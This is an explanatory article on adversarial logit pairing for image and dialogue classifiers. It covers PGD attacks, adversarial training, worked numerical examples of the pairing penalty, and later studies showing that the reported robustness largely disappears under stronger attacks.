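# Adversarial logit pairing: training models to give similar outputs on clean and perturbed inputs, and its use in dialogue understanding

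## Classifiers, perturbed inputs and adversarial training

Adversarial logit pairing is a method of training classifiers, the machine-learning models that sort inputs into categories. It adds a penalty to the training loss when the model's raw outputs differ between an input and an altered version of it. The method grew out of adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs altered to make it fail. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed it to make image classifiers harder to fool with small, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels. Einolghozati, Mohit and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness of Task Oriented Dialog Systems*, adapted it to dialogue systems, using paraphrases of requests as the altered inputs.

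### Logits, probabilities and loss

Take a classifier that sorts pictures into cats, dogs and horses. For every picture it computes three numbers, one per class. These are the logits. They can be any real numbers, and the largest one decides the prediction. To get probabilities out of them, the model applies the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum:

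$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the logits for cat, dog and horse are (4, 1, 0). The exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so the probabilities are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 (they sum to 1.01 because of rounding). Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so two inputs can have quite different logits and identical probabilities. For example, (14, 11, 10) gives the same probabilities as (4, 1, 0). Scaling the logits changes those differences, and doubling them to (8, 2, 0) raises the probability of cat to 0.997.

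The usual measure of a classifier's error in training is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. If the picture shows a cat, the loss is −ln 0.936, or about 0.07. Confident mistakes produce a much larger loss, about 3.07 if the picture shows a dog and 4.07 if it shows a horse. The training algorithm computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which changing the model's parameters would raise the loss fastest, and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. Each update takes one forward pass through the network to get the loss and one backward pass to get the gradient.

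### Adversarial examples and what the attacker may do

One can run the same calculation on the input, holding the parameters fixed, computing how each pixel affects the loss, and changing the pixels to increase it. If the model then makes a mistake, the changed input is an adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines this as an input designed to cause a mistake although it resembles a valid input to a human. Mądry and Kolter's tutorial slides, *Adversarial Robustness*, show a photograph that a classifier labels "pig" with 91% confidence. After they add a particular noise pattern, multiplied by 0.005, the same classifier labels it "airliner" with 99% confidence.

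The pattern has to be chosen deliberately. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* that random noise does far less damage, even at a much larger magnitude. A model can therefore do well on blurry or grainy pictures and still fail badly against an attacker who has computed the gradient.

Any claim that a model is robust assumes a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows. For images, the usual restriction is a limit, written ε, on the L-infinity norm of the perturbation, which is the largest change to any single pixel. With ε = 16 on the standard scale of 0 to 255, the attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than 16 levels.

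The limit on the perturbation has to be small enough that the original label stays correct. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out that, on a scale of 0 to 1, an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can label correctly. The L-infinity limit also does not describe what a real attacker would do. Kannan and colleagues call it a simplified task, which they chose because it suits benchmarks.

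A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker lacks this access, but definitions differ on whether the attacker can query the model. Kannan and colleagues assume not. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, a black-box attacker can submit inputs and read the predictions. The taxonomy reserves "gray-box" for cases in between, such as an attacker who has the architecture but not the parameters.

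How to interpret a black-box score depends on whether the attacker could query the target model. An attacker with query access can estimate the target's gradient from the scores it returns, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Otherwise, the attacker must build adversarial examples against another model and hope that they transfer to the target, which they often do.

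An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong answer chosen by the attacker. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, many of them dog breeds, so an untargeted attack can succeed by making the model mistake one terrier breed for a very similar one. Kannan and colleagues regard that as not very meaningful and report only targeted attacks on ImageNet, so their figures there are not directly comparable with accuracies under untargeted attack.

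### Projected gradient descent

The gradient attack that needs the least computation takes a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only the sign for each pixel, and moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, this would be the best possible attack, because the limit applies to each pixel separately and moving each one as far as allowed would raise the loss the most. But the loss of a neural network curves, so the direction that raises it at the original picture may not raise it a little further on.

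Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with this by taking many small steps and computing the gradient afresh at each one. (The name is slightly confusing, since the attacker climbs the loss; it is descent on the negative of the loss.) In the notation of Mądry and colleagues, where *L* is the loss, θ the model's parameters, *y* the correct label and α the step size, one step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

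Here *S* is the set of allowed perturbations. If a step leaves the allowed region around the original picture *x*, the projection Π moves the result back to the nearest point inside that region.

Mądry and colleagues trained their network for CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, against PGD with ε = 8, α = 2 and seven steps. Suppose one pixel has the value 100, so that it may range from 92 to 108. The attack first picks a random starting point in that range, say 103, and does the same for every other pixel. Then it computes the gradient of the loss. If a higher value for this pixel would raise the loss, the attack changes it to 105 and, if the sign of the gradient stays the same, to 107 and then 109. Because 109 is outside the limit, projection sets it back to 108. Under an L-infinity limit, projection is just this clipping, applied to each pixel separately. If the sign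 flips at a later step because other pixels have changed, the attack lowers the pixel's value again.

The random start distinguishes PGD from the earlier basic iterative method, which begins at the clean picture itself. *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a chapter of the notes to Mądry and Kolter's tutorial, explains why this matters. If a network is trained against attacks that always begin at the same point, its loss can become nearly flat at that point but steep close by, so an attack that begins there has little gradient to follow.

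A targeted attack works the same way, except that the attacker replaces the correct label with the desired wrong one and takes steps that lower the loss for that label.

### Training against the attack

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues state the aim as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

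The inner maximization finds the perturbation δ that most increases a given model's loss on a given example. The outer minimization finds the parameters that make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average over the data. Because the maximization is inside the minimization, the attacker chooses δ after the parameters are fixed and with full knowledge of them. A model that achieved a loss near zero would resist every perturbation in *S*, including those from attacks not yet invented.

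Training alternates between the two parts. For each small batch of examples, it runs PGD against the current model to perturb the inputs, computes the loss on the perturbed inputs with their original labels, and updates the parameters. Danskin's theorem justifies updating the parameters with the gradient at the worst-case perturbation. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because PGD finds only an approximate maximum and common network components are not differentiable everywhere. Mądry and colleagues still found that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

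Adversarial training can greatly reduce errors on attacked inputs. *From adversarial examples to training robust models* trains a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and attacks it with PGD at ε = 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1. After ordinary training, the network misclassifies about 1% of clean digits and 71% of attacked ones. After adversarial training, it misclassifies 2.8% of attacked digits, and its error rate on clean digits is no higher.

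MNIST is an unusually easy case, though. On CIFAR10, the wide network that Mądry and colleagues used reached 95.2% accuracy on clean images with ordinary training, but 87.3% with adversarial training. Because of this drop, many practitioners mix clean examples into adversarial training.

Adversarial training also takes more computation than ordinary training. An ordinary update takes one forward and one backward pass. An attack of *k* steps adds *k* more pairs of passes before the update, because each step needs a gradient with respect to the input. Each update therefore takes *k* + 1 pairs, or eight for the seven-step attack above, and training takes roughly *k* times as long. Kannan and colleagues use the same rule of thumb. Their adversarial training on ImageNet took about six days on 53 machines, each with its own graphics processor.

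### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Suppose an attacker runs PGD on 100 test images and the model still classifies 60 of them correctly. The model's worst-case accuracy on these images is then at most 60%, because worst-case accuracy is the share of inputs for which no allowed perturbation causes an error. For each of the 40 failures, the attacker has a perturbed image that proves the weakness. For the other 60, PGD did not find one with this number of steps and these starting points, but one may still exist. In terms of the min-max problem, PGD finds a high loss but not necessarily the highest, so it can underestimate the worst loss and overestimate the accuracy.

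A model's measured accuracy on perturbed inputs depends on the attack. At ε = 0.3, Mądry and colleagues measured 93.2% accuracy for their MNIST model against 40 steps of PGD from a single start, and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts. Their CIFAR10 model's accuracy fell from 50.0% against seven steps to 45.8% against twenty.

A model can look robust when tested only with a one-step attack and still fail against a stronger one. Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet model on one-step adversarial examples only. It scored 73.9% against a one-step attack at ε = 16, not far below its accuracy of about 78% on clean images. When they applied the same kind of attack repeatedly in small steps, its accuracy fell to 1.5%.

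Mądry and colleagues argue that PGD comes close to the true worst case, at least among attacks that rely on gradients. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjecture that other gradient-based attacks will not find much better perturbations. This is decent evidence, though they concede that isolated points with much higher loss may exist. The evidence comes from networks trained either in the ordinary way or against PGD, so it does not necessarily apply to a network trained with an additional loss term, which might make the gradients less informative (gradient masking) without removing the adversarial examples.

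The record since then supports caution. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers have repeatedly published defences that looked good against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. They call for testing each defence with attacks adapted to it. Mathematical certification instead guarantees that no allowed perturbation can succeed on a given input. When Kannan and colleagues wrote, such methods could guarantee much less robustness than adversarial training appeared to deliver.

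### Requests in words

A dialogue system that sets alarms or reports the weather also depends on classification. It has to identify the intent, which is the task the user is asking for, and the slots, which are the words that supply the details of that task. In Einolghozati and colleagues' example, "What's the weather in Sydney today", the intent is weather/find, "Sydney" fills the location slot and "today" fills the datetime slot. The intent determines which service the system calls, and the slots become the arguments of the call.

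The model chooses the intent by classifying the whole sentence, as an image classifier labels a whole picture, and finds the slots by classifying each word separately. It therefore computes one set of logits for the sentence and another for each word. Finding the slots is arguably harder, because the model must also identify where each slot begins and ends.

Most of the methods developed for images do not transfer easily to text. PGD can change a pixel's value from 103 to 105, but no word is a small step away from "Sydney" in the direction that raises the loss. Language models turn words into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and one can perturb those. But Einolghozati and colleagues point out that the perturbed numbers no longer correspond to any text, so nobody can check whether a person would notice the change.

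The number of words changed is also a poor guide to whether the meaning has changed. "Cancel the alarm" and "Pause the alarm" differ by one word, but they have different intents in the data that Einolghozati and colleagues used. "Are the roads icy" and "are there icy roads" differ in wording and word order but mean the same thing. A limit on the number of changed words would admit the first pair before the second, even though only the second pair keeps its meaning. Einolghozati and colleagues instead generated paraphrases automatically, without using the model's gradients, and kept those that changed the model's predicted intent for people to check and label. They acknowledge that this is a loose use of the word "adversarial", since nobody designed the individual sentences to fool the system.

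## The logit pairing penalty, step by step

Kannan and colleagues keep the adversarial training loss and add a second term, based on the squared distance between the model's logits for an image and for its perturbed version. The attack, the network and the way the trained model makes predictions stay the same.

### One training update

The algorithm starts with a small batch of *m* labelled images. It runs PGD against the current model to make a perturbed version of each image, which gives *m* pairs. It passes all 2*m* images through the network, keeps the logits, and computes the cross-entropy of every image, clean or perturbed, against the original label. Then, for each pair, it subtracts one set of logits from the other, squares the differences and adds them up. It averages these squared distances over the batch, multiplies the average by a coefficient λ, adds the result to the cross-entropy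 and updates the parameters.

Write *f*(*x*) for the logits of image *x*, *x̃* for its perturbed version, and *L* for cross-entropy. The loss is then

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[\,L(\theta,x_i,y_i) + L(\theta,\tilde{x}_i,y_i) + \lambda\,\lVert f(x_i)-f(\tilde{x}_i)\rVert_2^2\,\Big]$$

The first two terms are the adversarial training loss, in a variant that Kannan and colleagues call mixed-minibatch PGD, or M-PGD. It gives equal weight to the clean and perturbed versions of each image, whereas the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues counts only the perturbed version. Kannan and colleagues report that M-PGD worked better for them than solving the min-max problem literally, and that it helps to keep accuracy on clean images. Because a model can also lower the total by improving on clean images, the total no longer measures the worst case alone. Wiyatno and colleagues write the loss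 more generally, with adjustable weights α and 1 − α on the two cross-entropy terms.

The third term, the penalty, adds very little computation to M-PGD, which already computes the logits of both versions. Kannan and colleagues used the squared (L2) difference but noted that other distance measures, such as the sum of absolute differences, could also work.

Kannan and colleagues ran PGD as a targeted attack when training on ImageNet. PGD chooses the perturbed image by its effect on the cross-entropy, not by how far it moves the logits, so the logit gap that the penalty measures may not be the largest in the allowed region.

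### A worked pair

Take the cat photograph from the previous section, with logits (4, 1, 0) for cat, dog and horse. Suppose that PGD finds a perturbed version with logits (1, 3, 0), which the model classifies as a dog. The squared distance is

$$(4-1)^2 + (1-3)^2 + (0-0)^2 = 13$$

The model gives the correct class a probability of 0.936 on the clean image and 0.114 on the perturbed one, so the cross-entropies are 0.07 and 2.17. With λ = 0.5, the penalty term is 6.5, which is most of the pair's total loss of 0.07 + 2.17 + 6.5, or about 8.7.

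The penalty's gradient with respect to the clean logits is 2λ × (clean logits − perturbed logits), which is (3, −2, 0) here. Its gradient with respect to the perturbed logits has the opposite signs. The cross-entropy gradient with respect to each logit is the predicted probability, minus 1 for the correct class. Training moves against the gradient, so the table lists the push on each logit as the gradient with its sign flipped.

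| | Cat | Dog | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image, logits | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Push from cross-entropy | +0.06 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Push from the penalty (λ = 0.5) | −3 | +2 | 0 |
| Perturbed image, logits | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Push from cross-entropy | +0.89 | −0.84 | −0.04 |
| Push from the penalty (λ = 0.5) | +3 | −2 | 0 |

On the perturbed image, cross-entropy and the penalty both raise the cat logit and lower the dog logit. On the clean image, they have opposite effects. The model already classifies that image correctly, so the cross-entropy gradient is small, while the penalty has a large gradient that makes the model less confident.

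Moving the logits directly by a tenth of these amounts would change the clean logits to about (3.71, 1.20, 0.00) and the perturbed ones to about (1.39, 2.72, 0.00). The squared distance would fall from 13 to 7.7. Cross-entropy would fall from 2.17 to 1.61 on the perturbed image and rise from 0.07 to 0.10 on the clean one. Real training doesn't move the logits this neatly, because it changes parameters that affect every image at once.

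The penalty pushes the two images' logits toward each other by equal amounts, so by itself it would bring both to the midpoint, (2.5, 2, 0). There the model still predicts a cat, with a probability of about 0.59. But if the attack had moved the perturbed image's logits to (1, 5, 0), the midpoint would be (2.5, 3, 0), and the model would predict a dog for both images. The penalty doesn't use the label, so only the cross-entropy terms push the shared prediction toward the correct class.

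### Choosing λ

On MNIST, the exact value of λ mattered little between roughly 0.2 and 1, and Kannan and colleagues used 1. On SVHN, a set of photographed house-number digits, most values from 0.5 to 1 worked, and they used 0.5. Values above 2 gave about the same results there as adversarial training alone. They judged these values by accuracy under their own PGD settings, so the ranges might differ under a stronger attack.

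With λ = 1, which Kannan and colleagues describe as equal weighting, the penalty and the cross-entropy have equal coefficients but can differ greatly in size, as 13 and 2.24 do in the example. The size of the penalty also depends on the implementation. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) writes it as a squared L2 norm, which sums over the classes. Code that averages over the classes would get 4.3 instead of 13 for the same pair and would need a λ three times as large to have the same effect. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, λ would need to be a thousand times as large. A value of λ from one paper is therefore only a rough guide for another implementation.

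### Why pair an image with its own source

Kannan and colleagues argue that adversarial training leaves out useful information. The model learns to classify a perturbed photograph of a cat as a cat, but nothing in the loss links that photograph to the original. The penalty adds this link, which they hypothesise encourages the model to compute its logits from meaningful features, such as the position of the cat's ears, and to ignore the directions that an attack exploits.

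The first part of this argument is correct. The penalty adds information about how the model scores the wrong classes, which the label does not contain. Suppose the clean photograph again has logits (4, 1, 0) for cat, dog and horse, and the perturbed version now has (4, 0, 1). The model predicts "cat" for both with probability 0.936, so cross-entropy with a single correct label is the same. But the model scores dog slightly above horse for the clean image, and the perturbation reverses that order. The penalty reflects this difference, because the squared distance between the two sets of logits is 2.

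The pairing penalty adds an assumption about the data rather than new data. Adversarial training assumes that a small perturbation leaves the class unchanged, and pairing makes the stronger assumption that it should leave every logit unchanged.

There is some theoretical support for the idea that such an assumption helps. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, compare two ways of using altered copies of training examples in linear regression. One can add the copies to the training set with their original labels, or one can train on the originals and require the model to give the same output on each original and its copies. Let *d* be the number of input dimensions, *N* the number of original examples, σ² the variance of the noise in the labels, and *d*<sub>aug</sub> the number of dimensions that the alterations affect. If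 the alterations never change the correct answer, the expected excess error is

$$\frac{(d-d_{\text{aug}})\,\sigma^2}{N} \;\text{ with pairing,} \qquad \frac{(d-d_{\text{aug}}+d')\,\sigma^2}{N} \;\text{ with added copies,}$$

where *d*′ lies between 0 and *d*<sub>aug</sub> and depends on the alterations. One of their simulations has 30 dimensions, 50 examples and a noise variance of 1. When the alterations affect 20 dimensions, the error with pairing is 10/50, or 0.2. With added copies and a *d*′ of 10, it would be 0.4.

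If doubling some input never changes the answer, the correct weight on that input is zero. Requiring a model to give equal outputs before and after the doubling forces that weight to zero at once. A model trained only on more labelled copies has to estimate the weight from noisy labels, so some of the noise ends up in the estimate.

This result supports pairing as a way of learning from limited data. Yang and colleagues also found an advantage in classifying images from CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes. The result is much weaker evidence about attacks, because the alterations in the regression follow a fixed rule, whereas PGD chooses them to attack the current model, and because the theorem concerns average error, not the worst case. The analysis also imposes exact equality, which amounts to an infinite λ and makes sense only if the alterations preserve the labels.

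The second part of Kannan and colleagues' argument, about meaningful features, is weaker. The penalty compares only outputs, and two images can get identical logits because the model relies on the ears in both or because it relies on the background in both. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) raises a version of this objection, that ordinary logit pairing may align the perturbed image's output with a biased prediction, and proposes aligning it with a corrected target instead. A low penalty is also evidence of similar outputs only for the perturbations that PGD found during training.

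The penalty also creates a conflict on the clean image. Kannan and colleagues compare pairing to distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs, and they describe knowledge as passing from clean images to perturbed ones and vice versa. The transfer from perturbed images to clean ones is doubtful, because in the worked pair the model gives the good answer on the clean image and the penalty pulls that answer towards the bad one.

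Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) separate the two directions in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*. They call the pull on the perturbed image "purification" and the pull on the clean image "corruption". Their main experiments penalise differences in a network's internal activations rather than its logits, but that penalty also pulls both ways. With the two-way penalty, the gradients of the penalty and the classification loss pointed in opposing directions for over 40% of the parameters. This conflict was strong when they minimised only the corruption part and eased when they minimised only the purification part.

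Removing the pull on the clean image only partly fixes the problem. Waseda and colleagues tried it with two networks on both CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, and it improved both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack in only two of the four cases. In the smaller network on CIFAR10, accuracy under attack fell from 46.5% to 45.2%. They attribute this partly to the weaker penalty and partly to batch normalization, which rescales activations using statistics of the current batch, here a mix of clean and perturbed images. When they normalized the two kinds of image separately during training, the one-way penalty gave higher clean accuracy than the two-way penalty in all four cases and higher accuracy under attack in three.

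*Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* also reports that logit pairing raises robustness but visibly lowers clean accuracy. It suggests that forcing clean and adversarial logits to be close is unreasonable because the two kinds of example follow different distributions. It compares the relative sizes of the logits instead. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still uses the original form, minimising the distance between clean and adversarial logits as one of several terms added to an adversarial training loss.

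### Two earlier penalties on pairs

Penalising a model for giving different outputs on related images predates adversarial logit pairing. In *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (2016), Zheng, Goodfellow and colleagues paired each image with a copy containing added random Gaussian noise. They were concerned with accidental changes from compression, resizing and cropping. In one of their examples, a classifier gives "fox" a probability of 27% on one video frame and 63% on the next, although the frames look identical to a person.

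Stability training computes the ordinary task loss on the clean image and uses the noisy copy only in the penalty. Zheng and colleagues did this because training directly on noisy copies made the model worse at its task. On a benchmark for ranking similar images, it lowered the score from 7,312 to 6,300 with moderate noise and to 5,065 with stronger noise. For image ranking, their penalty was the L2 distance between the network's feature vectors for the two images. For classification, they compared predicted probabilities instead of logits.

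On heavily compressed ImageNet pictures, the method raised accuracy from 61.1% to 67.9%, and accuracy on the originals stayed at about 78%. It added little computation, because Zheng and colleagues applied it only to the final layers at the end of training. Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff later tested it as an alternative to data augmentation in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training* (2019). They found that it worked as well or better for specific transformations, and that it made models more robust to kinds of distortion absent from training.

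Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, instead group training images that share both a class and an identifier, such as several photographs of the same person wearing glasses, and penalise the variance of the logits within each group. This is meant to stop a classifier from relying on features such as brightness or image quality, which vary between pictures of the same object and may relate differently to the class after deployment. In one demonstration, the training pictures of people with glasses are of lower quality than those of people without, and the test pictures reverse this. An ordinary network's error rate rises from about 2% on pictures like those in training to at least 65% on the reversed pictures.

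For a group of two images, this variance is a quarter of the squared distance between their logits. If the clean and perturbed cat formed a group, the penalty would be 13/4, or 3.25. Adversarial logit pairing uses the same quantity up to a constant factor, and PGD creates the groups during training. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) point out this similarity in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* and add that Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen did not study perturbations of limited size.

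In earlier work, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen tested whether it helps to know which images belong together. In a simulation with 20,000 data points, only about 500 of which supplied grouping information, a standard linear classifier that ignored the groups had a test error of about 51% after the distribution shifted. With a sufficiently strong penalty, the error was close to zero. They also used the penalty with data augmentation, grouping each image with its altered copies, and needed fewer copies to reach the same test error than when they pooled all the images. In each case the groups varied in the same way as the test data, but an attacker has no reason to keep to that kind of variation.

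### Pairing unrelated images

If the benefit of adversarial logit pairing comes from linking an image to its source, then pairing images at random should achieve little. Kannan and colleagues tried this as an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see how much it contributed. In clean logit pairing, or CLP, they split a batch of *m* unperturbed images in half and pair each image in the first half with one in the second:

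$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(\theta,x_i,y_i) + \lambda\,\frac{2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m/2}\lVert f(x_i)-f(x_{i+m/2})\rVert_2^2$$

The two images usually belong to different classes, so matching their logits exactly would make classification impossible. To the researchers' surprise, CLP still led to high accuracy under PGD attacks on MNIST and SVHN. This counts against their explanation, or at least against its being complete, because CLP has no perturbed images to connect with clean ones.

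They suspected that CLP worked by making the logits smaller. Suppose an image of a cat has logits (4, 1, 0) and an image of a dog has (0, 5, 1). The squared distance between them is 33, and halving all six numbers reduces it to 8.25 without changing either prediction. To test their suspicion, they dropped the pairs and penalised the size of each image's logits directly, which they call logit squeezing. Wiyatno and colleagues give the penalty as λ times the average norm of the logits. For the cat, the L2 norm is √17, or about 4.1. On MNIST, logit squeezing did slightly better than CLP.

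Neither method runs an attack during training, so an update takes one forward and backward pass instead of the 41 needed for 40-step PGD training on MNIST. The penalty adds very little computation compared with the rest of the network, and that amount grows only with the number of logits, not with the image size or the number of layers. Kannan and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to the training images for both methods, and their best CLP results relied on it, but adding noise takes almost no computation. They hoped that CLP would lead to defences that require almost no extra computation. Mosbach and colleagues later found that the apparent robustness of both methods largely disappeared when they ran PGD with larger steps, more iterations and many restarts.

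## Robustness on images: the first results and the stronger attacks

In 2018, Kannan and colleagues reported that adversarial logit pairing made ImageNet classifiers far more resistant to white-box attacks than any earlier method had. Within months, other researchers ran the same kind of attack for longer, and the classifiers lost most of their reported accuracy.

### The original results

Kannan and colleagues compared mixed adversarial training (M-PGD) with and without the penalty on three datasets. The table shows the share of images each model classified correctly.

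| Dataset | Training | White-box attack | Black-box attack | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | M-PGD | 93.2% | 96.0% | 98.5% |
| MNIST | M-PGD with ALP | 96.4% | 97.5% | 98.8% |
| SVHN | M-PGD | 44.4% | 55.4% | 96.9% |
| SVHN | M-PGD with ALP | 46.9% | 56.2% | 96.2% |
| ImageNet | M-PGD | 3.9% | 36.5% | – |
| ImageNet | M-PGD with ALP | 27.9% | 46.7% | 72% |

The gains on the two digit datasets were modest. On MNIST, the penalty cut the error rate under a 40-step white-box attack from 6.8% to 3.6%. On SVHN, it raised accuracy under a 10-step attack by 2.5 points but lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.7 points.

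The ImageNet result attracted attention because nobody had shown that training against PGD could work on such a large dataset. Under white-box attack, earlier defences had scored 1.5% or less there, and the paper's abstract compares this with 27.9% for logit pairing. M-PGD alone scored 3.9%, which is the the baseline that isolates the effect of the penalty. The true class was among the model's five highest-scoring classes 55.4% of the time with the penalty and 10.3% without it.

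Kannan and colleagues used eight attacks on ImageNet and reported the lowest resulting accuracy. Some attacks took one step and others took several. They targeted either a random class or the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability. The multi-step attacks took at most 10 steps and could change a pixel by at most 2 levels per step and 16 levels in total.

The penalty also did better than two simpler ways of discouraging overconfidence. With the ResNet-101 network, ALP reached 30.2% under white-box attack. Label smoothing, which trains the model towards a probability slightly below 1 for the correct class, reached 1.6%. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, reached 0.1%.

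In the black-box tests, the attacker built adversarial examples on one model and used them against another. Until then, the best ImageNet defence against such attacks was ensemble adversarial training, which trains a model on examples generated against several other models and had a reported accuracy of 66.6%. Kannan and colleagues cut that accuracy to 47.1% with adversarial examples generated on an ALP model. The ALP model scored 46.7% in the paper's results table and 47.1% in its abstract and running text, so the two defences were about level. The drop in the ensemble-trained model's accuracy does not depend on whether the ALP model is robust, because a model that is easy to attack can still be a good source of adversarial examples.

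Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing also looked strong for methods that never run an attack in training. Under white-box attack, logit squeezing reached 86.4% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 93.2% for M-PGD, and clean logit pairing reached 39.1% on SVHN, compared with 44.4% for M-PGD. Part of the effect on MNIST came from the Gaussian noise that both methods add to the training images. The noise alone raised accuracy under PGD from nearly 0 to about 25%.

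Kannan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no proof that the true robustness was close to what they had measured, and that someone might develop attacks against their models. An existing kind of attack later succeeded against them.

### Running PGD for longer

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) tested an ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released with their code. They first ran the released evaluation code with 100 PGD steps instead of the default 20, which already lowered the accuracy significantly. Then they wrote their own version of PGD and ran it until it converged or reached 1,000 steps.

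With perturbations limited to 16 levels per pixel and target classes chosen at random, the model classified 0.6% of the images correctly and gave the attacker's chosen class for 98.6%. An untargeted attack left 0.1% correct. An undefended network also falls to roughly 0% at this limit. PGD needed more steps against the ALP model than against the undefended one, but it eventually succeeded about as often.

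Engstrom and colleagues also criticised the training objective in two ways. First, ALP minimises the loss on clean images as well as perturbed ones, which they argued fundamentally changes the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues.

They also objected to training on targeted adversarial examples. A targeted attack searches for an input that produces one preselected wrong label, so it can miss a different error that is easier to cause. Kannan and colleagues had used targeted attacks because earlier work recommended them for ImageNet, but that work recommended them for measuring robustness, not for training. Resistance to targeted attacks is also a weaker property, since an attacker who will accept any error has more ways to succeed.

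In private correspondence, Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but replied that their published figures came from different models, which they had not released. The test therefore did not directly refute the 27.9%. Mosbach and colleagues later pointed out another difference. According to them, the released model had learned to classify clean images only, while Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended ALP in combination with M-PGD. The loss that Engstrom and colleagues wrote down for ALP does have this reduced form:

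$$L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda\, D\big(f(x),\, f(x+\delta^*)\big)$$

Here δ\* is the perturbation that the attack finds and *D* is the distance between the two sets of logits. The loss omits *L*(θ, *x* + δ\*, *y*), the cross-entropy on the perturbed image. Since the penalty doesn't use the label, the loss rewards correct classification of the perturbed image only indirectly, through the clean image's logits.

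Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, ran a test that avoids both problems. They trained a new ResNet-101 on ImageNet with the settings that Kannan and colleagues had published, and kept the cross-entropy on both clean and perturbed images. The model scored 38.1% under a 10-step attack, compared with the original 30.2% for that network, and 2.1% under a 2,000-step attack. The two 10-step figures are not strictly comparable, because the original set of eight attacks was described too vaguely for Xie and Yuille to reproduce. But the fall to 2.1% is strong evidence that the original models would also have failed under a longer attack, and it does not depend on which models Kannan and colleagues released.

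### Larger steps and many restarts

Mosbach and colleagues tested all three 2018 methods on MNIST, CIFAR10 and Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Kannan and colleagues had not released any CLP or logit squeezing models, so Mosbach and colleagues trained their own. They first searched for the PGD step size and number of steps that lowered accuracy the most. Then they restarted the attack from many random points and counted an image as correct only if the model classified it correctly after every restart.

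On MNIST, the default attack took 40 steps of 2.55 levels from one starting point. The strongest attack took 200 steps of 50 levels from each of 10,000 starting points, which is 50,000 times as many gradient computations per image. On the other two datasets, the default attack took 10 steps of 2 levels from one starting point, and the strongest took 400 steps of 4 levels from each of 100 starting points. The perturbation was limited to 76.5 levels on MNIST and 16 levels on the other datasets. Only the attacks on Tiny ImageNet were targeted.

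Each table cell gives accuracy under the default attack, then under the strongest one. "Mixed" training uses equal parts clean and perturbed images.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 3.9% → 0.4% |
| CLP | 62.4% → 4.1% | 2.8% → 0.0% | 12.2% → 0.7% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% → 5.0% | 27.0% → 1.7% | 12.8% → 0.8% |
| ALP, cross-entropy on clean images only | 96.0% → 88.9% | 23.6% → 10.7% | 17.2% → 0.8% |
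| Mixed adversarial training | 95.6% → 88.2% | 18.6% → 7.3% | 25.1% → 9.4% |
| Mixed adversarial training with ALP | 97.2% → 89.9% | 21.8% → 10.5% | 26.3% → 13.5% |
| Perturbed images only | 95.2% → 88.0% | 16.0% → 6.7% | 25.5% → 16.3% |
| Perturbed images only, with ALP | 96.6% → 85.7% | 19.0% → 6.4% | 25.4% → 16.5% |

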